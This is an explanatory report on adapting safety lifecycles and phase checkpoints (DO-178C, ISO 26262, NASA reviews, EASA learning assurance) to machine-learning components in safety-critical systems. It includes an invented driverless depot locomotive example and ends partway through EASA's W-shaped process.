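# Safety Checkpoints in the AI Development Lifecycle: Phased Frameworks for Safety-Critical Applications

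## Safety lifecycles and what machine learning changes

A safety lifecycle is the ordered work by which engineers specify, build, test, release and maintain a system whose failure could injure people. Makers of aircraft, cars, trains, medical devices and industrial plant divide this work into phases of development or operation, each with its own inputs, activities and outputs. At a checkpoint between phases, they decide on stated evidence whether to proceed, go back or stop. Engineers designed these lifecycles for software that people write line by line, whereas machine learning produces software by fitting a model to data. Companies want to use such models to find runways in camera images, keep cars in lane and read medical scans. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from applying the existing lifecycles to trained models.

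### Hazards, risks and integrity levels

Safety engineers give a few everyday words strict meanings. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a train door that can open between stations. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of machine learning in cars, adopts this definition. No vehicle or machine is free of risk, so much of the work is agreeing how much risk is tolerable for each kind of failure.

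Developers assign each component an integrity level early, once they have analysed the hazards. This level is a grade of required rigour that depends on what happens if the component fails. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a neural network that identifies the type of lamp connected to an aircraft's onboard computer from the lamp's electrical response. If the network detects nothing in the cabin lighting, nobody is in danger because the emergency lights still work, so the technique falls under design assurance level (DAL) D. The same technique falls under DAL A, the highest level, in the emergency lighting, where detecting nothing is hazardous. Carmakers base their grade on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well a driver could control it, and how severe the injuries could be.

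The main standards each have their own scale.

| Standard | What it covers | Levels, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general; the parent of several sector standards | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| DO-178C with ARP4754B | Airborne software (DO-178C) and the aircraft systems around it (ARP4754B) | DAL E to DAL A |
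| IEC 62304 | Software in medical devices | Class A to Class C |

The two scales use opposite letter orders, so a level D function is among the most critical in a car but among the least critical in an aircraft.

### The V-model and its transition criteria

The V-model is the standard picture of such a lifecycle. The left arm of the V specifies the system in increasing detail, and the right arm works back up through tests, with a level of testing for each level of specification. In aviation, designers first list the functions the aircraft must perform and assign them to its systems. Safety engineers work through the ways each function could fail, rate each failure's severity from no safety effect to catastrophic, and set a maximum probability per flight hour for it. Those limits feed into the safety requirements. System designers then choose an architecture that can meet them, with duplicate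 units or monitors where a single failure would be too dangerous, and pass requirements on to individual pieces of hardware and software. The software team restates the requirements it receives as high-level requirements, refines these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code.

Testing then proceeds from the lowest level to the highest. Testers check pieces of code against the low-level requirements, the assembled software against the high-level requirements, and the complete system against the top-level requirements. These checks are verification, which means checking that something meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification, or the finished system, suits the real need. A landing aid could pass every test in its specification and still fail validation because the specification didn't cover fog. The system is released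 when the evidence is complete at every level and, in regulated industries, the authority has accepted it.

Transition criteria are the conditions that must hold before a phase may begin or end. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's own engineers, lists DO-178C's section on them under the software lifecycle. Developers choose their own criteria but must write them down during planning, before the work the criteria apply to. Quality assurance staff enforce them, according to *Avionics Development Transitions*, a guide by the training company AFuzion. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), a consultancy's sample form, lists, for example, what reviewers check before a team leaves the requirements process. They check whether each high-level requirement is verifiable, whether any conflicts with the target computer's response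 times or input and output hardware, and whether someone has justified every departure from the project's requirements standards.

Under DO-178C, a team may start a process before all its inputs are complete, as long as the entry criteria hold. It may also return to an earlier process when it finds an error.

### The machine-learning lifecycle

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) is the usual reference for how a trained model is developed, and it divides the work into four stages. One of its examples is a model that classifies British road signs, with requirements derived from those of a self-driving car for use in the United Kingdom.

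In the data management stage, developers collect samples, label them and convert them to a consistent form. Where real samples are too rare, expensive or dangerous to gather, they add artificial or altered ones, a step known as augmentation. They also analyse the data to see what it lacks. The stage produces two separate datasets, one for training and one for verification.

Model learning is the stage in which the model is trained. An engineer chooses a type of model and a loss function, which measures the model's error as a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to minimize that error. The engineer also sets hyperparameters, which are the training algorithm's settings. Training may start from an existing model built for a related task. If the trained model performs too poorly, the team returns to the data management stage to get more or better data.

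In model verification, the team measures the model's error on verification data kept out of training. This data may include examples chosen to probe a particular weakness. Sometimes the team can also prove mathematically that the model has a certain property. If verification fails, the team returns to one of the two earlier stages, depending on what went wrong. The last stage, model deployment, covers integrating the model with conventional components, monitoring it in operation and updating it. Data from operation can be used in a new round of training.

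Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for the frequent checks they run during training to tune the algorithm, whereas in software engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, it means an independent assessment of whether the system satisfies its intended users. Only the independent assessment bears on safety, but a checkpoint record that lists validation as complete could refer to either.

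### Where the two fail to fit

Replacing coding with the four stages at the bottom of the V creates a problem with requirements. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what makes an image a stop sign, so developers supply labelled examples, which serve as the low-level requirements. Luettig and colleagues place the data at that level. A review of low-level requirements thus becomes a review of a dataset, and reviewers need some way to decide when the dataset is complete. But if the dataset is the specification, nothing in it can be wrong, and a model that fails on snow-covered signs still conforms to a dataset without snow. Developers can avoid this circularity only with a description of the intended operating conditions that does not come from the data. This description, called an operational design domain (ODD), covers things like weather, place, speed and lighting.

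Machine learning also undermines traceability. DO-178 requires every line of code to trace to a requirement and every requirement to trace to code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that this ensures each line has a reason to be there and no requirement goes unaddressed. A neural network's code is short and generic, and its behaviour is determined by its weights. A large network may have hundreds of millions of them, and an engineer generally cannot identify which ones implement a given requirement.

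Code coverage is also a poor test measure for neural networks. Testers of conventional software record how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree. A single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The figure is correct but doesn't help testers find these gaps. Borg and colleagues found the same problem in ISO 26262, whose software part calls for code inspection and coverage measurement.

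Conventional projects usually return to an earlier phase to correct a mistake, whereas machine-learning teams return because they could not have known beforehand what data the task would need. They train, measure, collect more data and train again. Transition criteria can accommodate this iteration, since DO-178C allows re-entry, but a measured level of performance has to replace "requirements complete and reviewed" as the criterion. Iteration also weakens the evidence, because a team that tests successive models on the same verification set ends up choosing models that suit that set, and the data are no longer truly unseen.

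Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, consider the V-model suitable for such systems only to a limited extent and redraw it as a repeating cycle. The practices they compare include Tesla's. The company runs a new network silently in customers' cars, uses more than 200 triggers to detect when its predictions look wrong, and retrains it on the data it collects. In aviation, by contrast, any update to certified software requires a new certification, according to Luettig and colleagues.

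The last mismatch between existing lifecycles and machine learning appears only in service. Conventional safety analysis covers random hardware failures and mistakes in specification, design or code. A learned component can also get worse without either, because operating conditions have moved away from the data behind the model. Engineers call this drift. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. Even if tests show that the model meets it, designers must make sure that the remaining 2% does not endanger anyone. The 98% also holds only for data distributed like the test data, which may not match everything inside the ODD. If a new sign design appears on the roads, the figure no longer holds, and no component reports a fault. Existing lifecycles cover operation and maintenance, but they focus mostly on broken parts and deliberate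 changes.

### The 2021 gap analysis

The aviation industry has documented these problems most formally. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, which published a statement of concerns in spring 2021 as EUROCAE ER-022 and SAE AIR6988. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the software, hardware and system standards for airborne and ground equipment. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), is described as a "gap analysis" meant to establish how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

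Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, summarise the committee's findings. Existing methods do not address probabilistic design techniques or specifications that consist of data. Requirements are harder to capture and trace when data defines the model. Training data may have gaps, and conventional checks are poor at finding the unintended behaviour that results. The committee also raised two concerns beyond the comparison of lifecycles. Engineers and pilots may be unable to interpret what a model does, and a component whose performance is statistical has to work alongside systems that engineers treat as fully predictable.

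Sources differ in how severely they judge traditional certification methods. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reports that they are "not adequate" for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that new means of compliance will follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, which leaves room to keep them and add to them. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a certification group based in Toulouse, is harsher, arguing that even where a standard is applicable to machine learning, following it may not achieve the purpose of certification. For example, a team could satisfy the letter of the test coverage objective with one test. Such failures are easy to miss because the reasoning that leads from DO-178C's objectives to safe software is largely implicit. NASA researchers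 had to reconstruct it in a report for the FAA.

The gap is also narrower for low-criticality software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviewed the aviation standards for level D and found that standard methods could meet every applicable objective, provided that the model learns from labelled examples and does not change in operation. This is probably partly because DO-178C demands less at level D. According to Luettig and colleagues, developers may need to provide assurance only for high-level requirements at level D, but for all requirements from level C upwards. The training data correspond to the low-level requirements, which level D does not cover.

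Other industries report much the same. Workshops that Borg and colleagues held with Swedish automotive experts confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) sees a gap between AI techniques and those that conventional safety standards recommend. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) advises developers to close this gap with "alternative safety arguments". In aviation, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324, the replacement process standard that is to follow from the gap analysis, as under development.

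### Four positions

Developers, regulators and researchers have taken four positions on how to handle machine learning in safety-critical systems. One is to extend the certified development process, keeping the V-model and its integrity levels and adding phases and objectives for data and training. Another is to build a safety case alongside development: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Some engineers would rather limit how much safety depends on the learned component, for instance by adding a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the component in operation and triggers a safe response when it crosses a limit. Others would keep approval open after release, so that developers and regulators revisit it as the model, the data or the operating conditions change.

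## A phased AI lifecycle with a safety checkpoint at each transition

The four positions differ in where they place checkpoints and what they call the phases, so comparing them requires a common lifecycle. Seven phases are enough to cover a system with a learned component from first idea to decommissioning. No standard divides the work in exactly this way, which puts the data, training and verification stages described by Ashmore and colleagues between the conventional phases that come before and after coding.

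1. Concept and hazard analysis: engineers describe what the system is for and work out how it could injure someone, how often and how badly.
2. Safety requirements and ODD: they turn each hazard into requirements, including some for the learned component, and write down the conditions in which the system will work.
3. Data: the team collects and labels examples, and testers set up a separate collection for verification.
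4. Training: engineers choose a type of model, train it and tune it.
5. Model verification: testers check the finished model against its requirements, apart from the rest of the system.
6. Integration and system validation: engineers install the model in the vehicle or machine and find out whether the whole is safe in real conditions.
7. Operation, change and retirement: the operator runs and monitors the system, the developer updates it, and eventually the operator takes it out of service.

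As under DO-178C, a team may start a phase before the previous one is complete. Labelling can start while engineers are still revising the requirements, for example, though the team may then have to label everything again. Once a phase passes its checkpoint, later work may rely on its results. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) models a similar reference lifecycle on IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and describes its phases as a logical sequence that a team can follow with a waterfall, a V-model or a spiral. In the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, written for government systems, a problem found at any stage can lead to changes in the requirements, design, data, model or tests.

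### Team checks, independent review and authorisation

Checkpoints differ most in who makes the decision. In a team check, the people who did the work compare it with a written list of exit criteria and record the result. This is quick enough to do every week, and it catches missing files, skipped steps and scores below a threshold. It rarely catches a mistaken assumption, because the whole team is likely to share it. In an independent review, the reviewers did not do the work and do not answer to its manager. They examine the evidence and report their findings, but usually cannot stop the project. In formal authorisation, a named person or body decides whether to approve the work, can refuse, and signs for the result.

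NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) distinguishes a spacecraft project's internal reviews from those run by a standing review board, a panel that normally follows the project from its requirements until shortly before launch. Members come from outside the project's management chain, and NASA screens them for financial and organisational conflicts of interest. The chair may observe the project's internal reviews but may not serve on them. The board can make recommendations but has no authority to direct the project. It rates the project green, yellow or red on six criteria, including technical approach and risk management, and may accept a deficiency at an early review that it would not accept at a later one.

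A single official, the Decision Authority, makes the decision. NASA (2024) set out this arrangement in an interim directive on space flight projects that ran for a year from December 2024. For projects that carry astronauts or significant radioactive material, or cost more than $2 billion, the Decision Authority is the agency's Associate Administrator unless they delegate the role. For smaller projects, it is the head of the responsible directorate. Higher-stakes projects thus need a more senior official, much as higher integrity levels need more rigour. At each Key Decision Point, the official decides whether the project may enter the next phase and signs a memorandum recording the decision, its limits and any further actions. NASA also allows a project to proceed with "liens", which are problems it must clear by an agreed date. A project that fails may fix its deficiencies and try again,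 or NASA may end it.

NASA also distinguishes being ready for a review from passing it. In its systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, entrance criteria set out the minimum a project must have done before a review, and success criteria set out what the reviewers must find. For a new mission's first review, the entrance criteria include a concept detailed enough to show that the mission is technically feasible, and the success criteria include unambiguous, mutually consistent objectives. Reviews take place when the entrance criteria are met, regardless of the scheduled date. One to three months beforehand, the project manager, the review board's chair and the director of the NASA centre involved assess whether the project will be ready, and any disagreement goes to the Decision Authority.

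Three features of this system need changing for a learned component. First, many of NASA's success criteria are matters of judgement, such as whether a cost estimate is "credible" or a plan for reducing risk appears "reasonable". Experienced reviewers can apply such words to a rocket, but far fewer people have seen enough failures of trained models to judge one this way. Second, NASA lets a project begin some reviews with issues still open from the last one, as long as it has a timely plan to close them. That is sensible for a late document but dangerous for a gap in training data, because everything built afterwards depends on the data. Third, NASA normally dissolves a project's board after reviewing whether the project is ready to operate. Drift can begin later, so somebody independent has to keep monitoring a learned component.

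### What is decided at each transition

The table applies the three kinds of checkpoint to the seven phases. The final row covers decisions within the last phase, because no phase follows it.

| Phase coming to an end | Question decided | Evidence required | Who decides | After a failure, return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Do the engineers know how the system could hurt someone, and is the project worth pursuing? | List of hazards with their severity and frequency; a tolerable rate for each | The project's sponsor, after independent review | Concept and hazard analysis, or stop |
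| Safety requirements and ODD | Would a system that met these requirements be safe enough in these conditions? | A calculation or argument from each hazard to a requirement; an ODD based on surveys of the site | A safety manager outside the project, after independent review | Concept and hazard analysis |
| Data | Do the data cover the ODD, and are the labels right? | Counts for each combination of conditions; an audit of the labels; proof that the test data are separate | The data team's leader, by team check; the testers confirm the separation | Data, or requirements if nobody can collect data for part of the ODD |
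| Training | Is this version good enough to justify using up test data on it? | Results on development data; reasons for design choices; a frozen copy of the model | The training team's leader, by team check | Training or data |
| Model verification | Does the frozen model meet its requirements on data its developers have never seen? | Results for each condition; the number of attempts so far | The head of testing, who does not report to the project manager | Training, data or requirements, depending on the cause |
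| Integration and system validation | Is the complete system safe enough to use here? | Trials in real conditions; tests of timing and faults; the full safety argument; a monitoring plan | A regulator or the operator's safety authority, by formal authorisation on an independent assessor's advice | Integration, or the phase where the fault arose |
| Operation, change and retirement | Does the evidence still apply, or must the system change or leave service? | Logs, incident reports, and a description of any proposed change | Whoever authorised release, for any change that affects safety | The earliest phase that the change affects |

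The development team can do its own checks in the data and training phases, because it repeats these phases many times and convening an outside panel for each round would halt the work. The requirements need outside review much more. If a requirement is wrong, a model that meets it will still pass testing, and the mistake may not surface until trials of the complete system or an accident.

When a model fails verification, the team has to find the cause before deciding which phase to return to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes a useful distinction with the example of a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may not learn it because only a few training images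 show it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because engineers tuned its settings for the best overall score. These failures look alike in test results but need different repairs. If cars will actually encounter the Chinese sign, the ODD is wrong and the team returns to the requirements. If the detector saw too few images of the rare sign, the team returns to the data phase. If the settings are poor, the team returns to training, but retraining alone would not fix the other two failures.

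### What makes a criterion usable

A checkpoint is only as effective as its criteria. A criterion is usable if the team sets it in advance, it relates to a hazard, two people can apply it and agree on the result, and a bad system can fail it.

Fixing the criterion in advance matters because people who have spent a year on a model tend to find reasons to accept it. If no threshold has been set and the model detects 99.2% of pedestrians, someone could argue that 99% is enough. At NASA, the technical team, the project manager and the review chair agree on the success criteria before the review. If a project needs to change a criterion after seeing results, whoever approved the original should approve the change and record the reason.

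A requirement can be measurable without being numerical, as long as two assessors looking at the same evidence would agree on whether it has been met. "The model is robust" is too vague to meet this standard. "The model detects every person in 1,000 test encounters in heavy rain" is specific enough, and so is a rule that a stated number of independent experts must have approved the written reasons for choosing a type of model.

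It is easy to choose a performance metric that does not reflect the hazard. Most images from a camera on the front of a train show empty track, so a detector that never reported a person would be right about nearly all of them, but it would be lethal because it would miss every person on the track. The useful metric is the share of people the detector misses, counted in a way that matches how people get hurt.

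Every neural network passes a code coverage criterion, so the criterion cannot identify unsafe models. Other ineffective criteria are harder to recognize. For example, a model that does not work at night can pass a test that uses only clear daylight images. One way to find such criteria is to test a deliberately bad model, perhaps one trained on a tenth of the data. If that model passes, the criterion provides no protection.

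### From known weaknesses to criteria

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deriving safety criteria from a published list of weaknesses in machine learning, such as wrong labels, drift and sensitivity to weather. Starting from a list makes engineers less likely to miss criteria than writing them from scratch for every project. Engineers strike out the weaknesses that do not apply and break the rest into goals specific to their system. For each goal they write a requirement that is either met or not met. They then measure, make repairs and measure again until every requirement is met. The results go into a table that shows the lifecycle stage at which each requirement applies, so an engineer can filter it for the data stage, for example, to get the checklist for that checkpoint.

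The method's test case is a driverless regional train, specifically a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. The labels are a weak point because one annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. The method therefore requires labelling to follow quality guidelines, annotators to pass a test on them, and an inspector to review more than a set percentage of the labels. Engineers also train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones, and compare the two on accurately labelled test images. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, label errors of that kind matter and the team must control them. The result applies to the real network only if it was trained with the same setup as the two in the comparison.

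Artificial images are a second weakness. A railway has few real pictures of accidents, so it must simulate some. Schnitzer and colleagues require the network to score similarly on real and artificial images. Because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares, they consider this test insufficient and also compare the patterns of activity inside the network. If the patterns differ too much, the artificial images are suspect even when the scores match.

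For robustness, the network must reach a minimum score in each difficult condition the operational design domain (ODD) includes, such as poor light, bad weather, or dust and droplets on the lens. Engineers also look for conditions that nobody thought to list. They leave out deliberate attacks on the camera because such attacks are very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. Experts in safety, AI and the application must approve a written argument for leaving them out.

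This is a good way to avoid forgetting something, but it leaves open the hardest part, which is setting the thresholds. Nearly all the thresholds in the case study are symbols, and a team of experts has to supply the numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how each one affects the safety of the whole system. They also say that the method doesn't estimate the probability of harm. A team could satisfy every line of the table and still need the hazard analysis to find out how often its train will hit someone.

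### Why the training team must not see the test data

In the lifecycle that Hodge and colleagues describe, independent testers verify the model, and only the training data are available while it is learning. The test data are held back because a test estimates how the model will handle situations it has not met. If the model trained on the test images, it may have memorised them, and a high score would not show whether it can recognise a pedestrian in a new image.

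Most leaks of test data into training are less obvious. An engineer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test data for training, even though the algorithm never received them. Randomly splitting video frames has a similar effect, because consecutive frames are almost identical and many training images will have near copies in the test set. Splitting by recording day, place and person avoids this. It is even better for the testers to collect their own data and store them where the training team has no access.

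Reusing a test set weakens this separation. A team that learns its model failed on cyclists will add cyclists to the training data, which is the right response, but the old test set is then less useful for finding other problems.

Retries weaken a checkpoint even if the team learns nothing from them. Suppose a poor model has a 10% chance of passing a given test. If a team submits ten equally poor versions whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Using new test data for each attempt does not fix this, because the problem comes from the number of attempts.

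Testers can limit the damage from repeated testing by reporting which condition failed without sharing the images, keeping several unopened test sets in reserve, and giving each used set to the training team. The verification record should state how many attempts came before the successful one, and the plan should set a maximum. Data on rare and dangerous situations are expensive, and each test uses up some of the supply, so the checkpoint after training is used to decide whether a version is worth testing.

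### An invented example: the depot locomotive

Suppose a freight company wants a driverless locomotive to move wagons around a fenced depot at up to 15 km/h. A camera films the track ahead, and the brakes engage when a neural network detects a person in the images. The example and all its figures are invented.

#### Concept and hazard analysis

The main hazard is that the network misses a person and the locomotive hits them. The company's safety board will tolerate at most one harmful collision from this cause per ten million hours of running (10⁻⁷ per hour). Brake failures have a separate target. Depot records show one person on the track ahead per 100 hours. Engineers estimate that the person would step clear in half of missed detections and be harmed in the other half.

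A reviewer from another division compares the list of hazards with accident reports from similar depots. She finds that the team considered people walking across the track but not the fitters who kneel beside the rails to repair the points. The team adds the fitters to the list, and the company's operations director, who is paying for the project, approves the next phase.

#### Safety requirements and ODD

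Harmful collisions per hour equal the number of encounters per hour, times the share that the network misses, times the share of misses that end in harm. The allowed miss rate is therefore

10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter,

or one person missed in 50,000. At one encounter per 100 hours, the locomotive would run for five million hours between misses.

The engineers also have to define a miss. At 15 km/h, with a one-second delay before braking and wet rails that allow a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the locomotive needs about 21.5 metres to stop. They count a person as missed if the network has not detected them by the time the locomotive is 25 metres away. They count each encounter once, regardless of how many images it spans. Counting images instead would make the network look better than it is, because someone in dark clothes against a dark wall may be invisible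 in 30 consecutive images that all lead to the same collision.

The ODD covers day and floodlit night, dry weather and rain, and people who are standing, walking or kneeling. The locomotive stays parked in fog. An independent assessor checks the arithmetic and visits the depot at night to see whether the description is true. She also notes that the requirement is only as reliable as its inputs, so the locomotive will have to count encounters in service. The company's safety manager, who is outside the project, accepts the requirements.

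#### Data and training

The data team films volunteers and dummies as well as ordinary depot traffic, and collects 30,000 encounters. The exit criterion is at least 2,000 encounters for each kind of lighting, weather and posture. The data pass, with 9,000 encounters at night and 5,000 with people kneeling. A second annotator relabels a sample and disagrees with fewer than 1% of the labels, which is within the limit. Meanwhile, the testers film their own encounters on other days with other volunteers, and the training team has no access to this footage.

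The training team sets aside a tenth of its data, 3,000 encounters, for tuning. The model must have no misses in these encounters, and after several weeks one version meets this criterion. The team's leader records the reasons for the main design choices, freezes the model and hands it over.

#### Model verification fails

The testers have 12,000 encounters, 1,000 for each of the 12 combinations of lighting, weather and posture. The network passes only if it has no misses. Proving that it meets the allowed miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would take many more encounters, but this test can expose a bad model. A network with ten times the allowed miss rate would have only about a 9% chance of passing.

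The network misses nine people, all of them kneeling at night. A criterion based on the average might have passed it, because it detects more than 99.9% of people overall. But in the 2,000 encounters with someone kneeling at night, the miss rate is 0.45%, or 225 times the allowed average. If one in 20 encounters at the depot is of this kind, these misses alone would bring the overall miss rate to more than eleven times the allowed average.

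The head of testing refuses to pass the model. The requirements are not at fault, because the ODD includes kneeling fitters. The data team then counts its encounters by combination of posture and lighting and finds only 60 with people kneeling at night, because its volunteers had done nearly all their kneeling by day. The data had passed anyway because the exit criterion counted posture and lighting separately. The training team saw nothing wrong because its tuning data came from the same collection.

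The project returns to the data phase, where the team rewrites the criterion to require 2,000 encounters for every combination. The safety manager approves the change, and the volunteers spend several nights beside the rails. After retraining, the new version passes the team's check. The testers give the old test set to the training team and use a fresh set of 12,000 encounters, in which the network misses nobody. They record this as the second of three permitted attempts.

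#### Integration and system validation

On the real locomotive, the delay between image and braking is 1.6 seconds, longer than in the laboratory because the onboard computer is slower. This increases the stopping distance to about 24 metres, just within the 25-metre limit. Engineers cover the lens, cut the power to the camera and confirm that the locomotive stops each time. It then runs for three months with a driver aboard who can brake.

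An independent assessor reviews the whole record, including the failed verification, and advises the safety authority for the depot. The authority could refuse authorisation, or make the company add a second sensor so that less depends on the camera. Instead, it authorises this version of the network for use at this depot at up to 15 km/h.

#### Operation, change and retirement

A year later the company opens a workshop on the far side of the track. The locomotive's log shows that it now meets a person every 50 hours. The network and camera have not changed, but the formula now gives an allowed miss rate of 10⁻⁵, half the rate on which the authorisation was based. The company cuts the running hours and returns to the requirements phase. Engineers decide to build a footbridge rather than try to improve the network and verify it against the stricter figure. After two months the log shows encounters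 back at one per 100 hours. The authority reviews the count and lets normal running resume.

When the company replaces the locomotive, it must pass a final checkpoint, as a NASA project does before decommissioning a spacecraft. The safety authority checks that people can still move wagons safely during the changeover, then withdraws the authorisation. Another depot that wants to use the old network will have to start by counting the people on its own track.

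## Aviation: adding learning phases to the certified development process

The case for keeping the certified development process is strongest in aviation. An aircraft maker begins by working out what could happen if a function fails and how often that failure would be tolerable. This assessment is the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the software, because an aircraft that lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway is in the same danger. Flight tests of the finished aircraft also stay the same. Machine learning replaces the steps in between, where engineers now collect data and train a model instead of writing detailed requirements and code. If new objectives can cover those steps, the industry can keep the rest of a process that its engineers and inspectors already know.

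In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers its existing certification rules for aircraft systems still valid, provided that applicants have new ways to show compliance. EASA calls this addition "learning assurance". It covers the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on.

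Issue 02 consists mainly of numbered objectives for the applicant, usually a manufacturer, and EASA suggests ways to achieve many of them. The objectives are guidance, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for a design the existing rules were not written to cover.

### The W-shaped process

EASA draws the lifecycle as a W, which is a V with a second dip. The first descent runs from requirements through data management to training, and the first rise leads to verification of the trained model. In the second descent, engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer. The second rise runs through another verification to tests of the whole system. Conventional methods still cover the top of the W, and the new objectives cover the rest. Components without machine learning go through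 an ordinary V at the same time.

| Step in the W | Phase in the common lifecycle | Part of one objective |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture | Safety requirements and ODD | DA-03: "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" |
| Data management | Data | DM-01: "collect data in accordance with the defined ODD" |
| Learning process management and model training | Training | LM-04: "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
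| Learning process verification | Model verification | LM-13: "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" |
| Model implementation | Between model verification and integration | IMP-01: "capture the requirements pertaining to the ML model implementation process" |
| Inference model verification and integration | Integration and system validation | IMP-06: verify that no transformation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" |
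| Requirements verification | Integration and system validation | DA-10: "Each of the captured AI/ML constituent requirements should be verified" |

The "AI/ML constituent" is the learned component together with the software that prepares its input and processes its output.

### From requirements to a trained model

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a network that illustrates the first half of the W. During landing, the network finds the runway in camera images and outputs a box around it, the positions of the runway's corners and a confidence score. Based on an analysis of hazards and the failures that could cause them, the developers assigned the network DAL C and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The probability is per approach because the network runs only during that part of a flight.

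Under EASA's objectives, the applicant would pass this figure down to the constituent along with requirements on function, security, monitoring and interfaces. The applicant would also turn the aircraft's operating conditions into an ODD for the network, adding conditions that matter only to the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the conditions the aircraft flies in. If the aircraft can land in weather that the network cannot handle, the crew needs another way to find the runway.

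Some requirements appear only during this work. For example, engineers may discover that the network needs a certain image resolution that no aircraft-level requirement specifies. EASA wants applicants to send every such derived requirement back to the safety engineers, who check whether it changes the hazard analysis. This partly addresses the loss of traceability, because a team can at least trace a requirement to the data and record the decisions made in training.

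In data management, the applicant first sets quality requirements, then checks the data against them at every step. For the runway detector, outside companies labelled the images in batches, following precise instructions, and the developers inspected a random sample of each batch. EASA permits such outsourcing as long as the applicant sets the quality the supplier must reach. The applicant then splits the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set. It must be able to trace all three to their sources and reproduce every operation performed on them.

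One way to check whether the data cover the ODD is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples for every combination of ranges. Ten conditions with five ranges each already produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and most would have no examples in any real collection. EASA adds that nobody can list all the backgrounds that might appear in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

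The runway project avoided part of this problem by including every runway the aircraft would use in the training data, an approach its developers call "healthy overfitting". The network therefore never has to handle an unknown runway, although it still has to handle new weather and light. However, the approval doesn't carry over to other airports. EASA treats use at another airport as a change of installation, so the applicant must revisit the ODD, collect more data and address the training and verification objectives again.

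Before training begins, the applicant records the type of model, the loss function, the acceptable levels of robustness and the performance it expects on each dataset. It also confirms that the model will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept systems that do. The training process must be reproducible. The runway developers, for example, ran their software in a deterministic mode, which removes random variation between runs.

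Testers then measure the trained model on the test set and pass the result to the safety engineers, who need the actual error rate for their calculations. The testers also add small disturbances, such as sensor noise, to the inputs to see whether the output changes too much. They test the model in snow and fog, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on inputs designed to fool it. Under a separate objective for the training algorithm, the team should get a similar model if a few training examples change or training starts from different random weights. When a model fails, the team returns to the data or the training settings, and EASA warns that the team may then need a new test set.

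### Why the process verifies one model twice

After the model passes these tests, engineers modify it to run on the aircraft. They freeze its weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the file to a format the aircraft's computer can read. They may also change the arithmetic or substitute faster algorithms, and then compile the result. EASA calls the final version the inference model.

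Suppose a runway detector reports a runway whenever its confidence reaches 0.5. On the training computer, an image of a runway in haze scores 0.503. The aircraft's computer stores numbers less precisely, so the same image scores 0.498, and the detector reports nothing. The first verification takes place before conversion, so it cannot find this error.

A single test at the end could reveal a problem, but the team would not know whether the data, the training or the conversion caused it. Testing before and after conversion gives the team two results to compare. EASA asks applicants to set tolerances for the difference in advance, assess how the two computers differ, measure performance again on the test data and explain any divergence. Reusing the test set helps here because, with identical images, the team can much more easily attribute a change in the score to the conversion or the computer.

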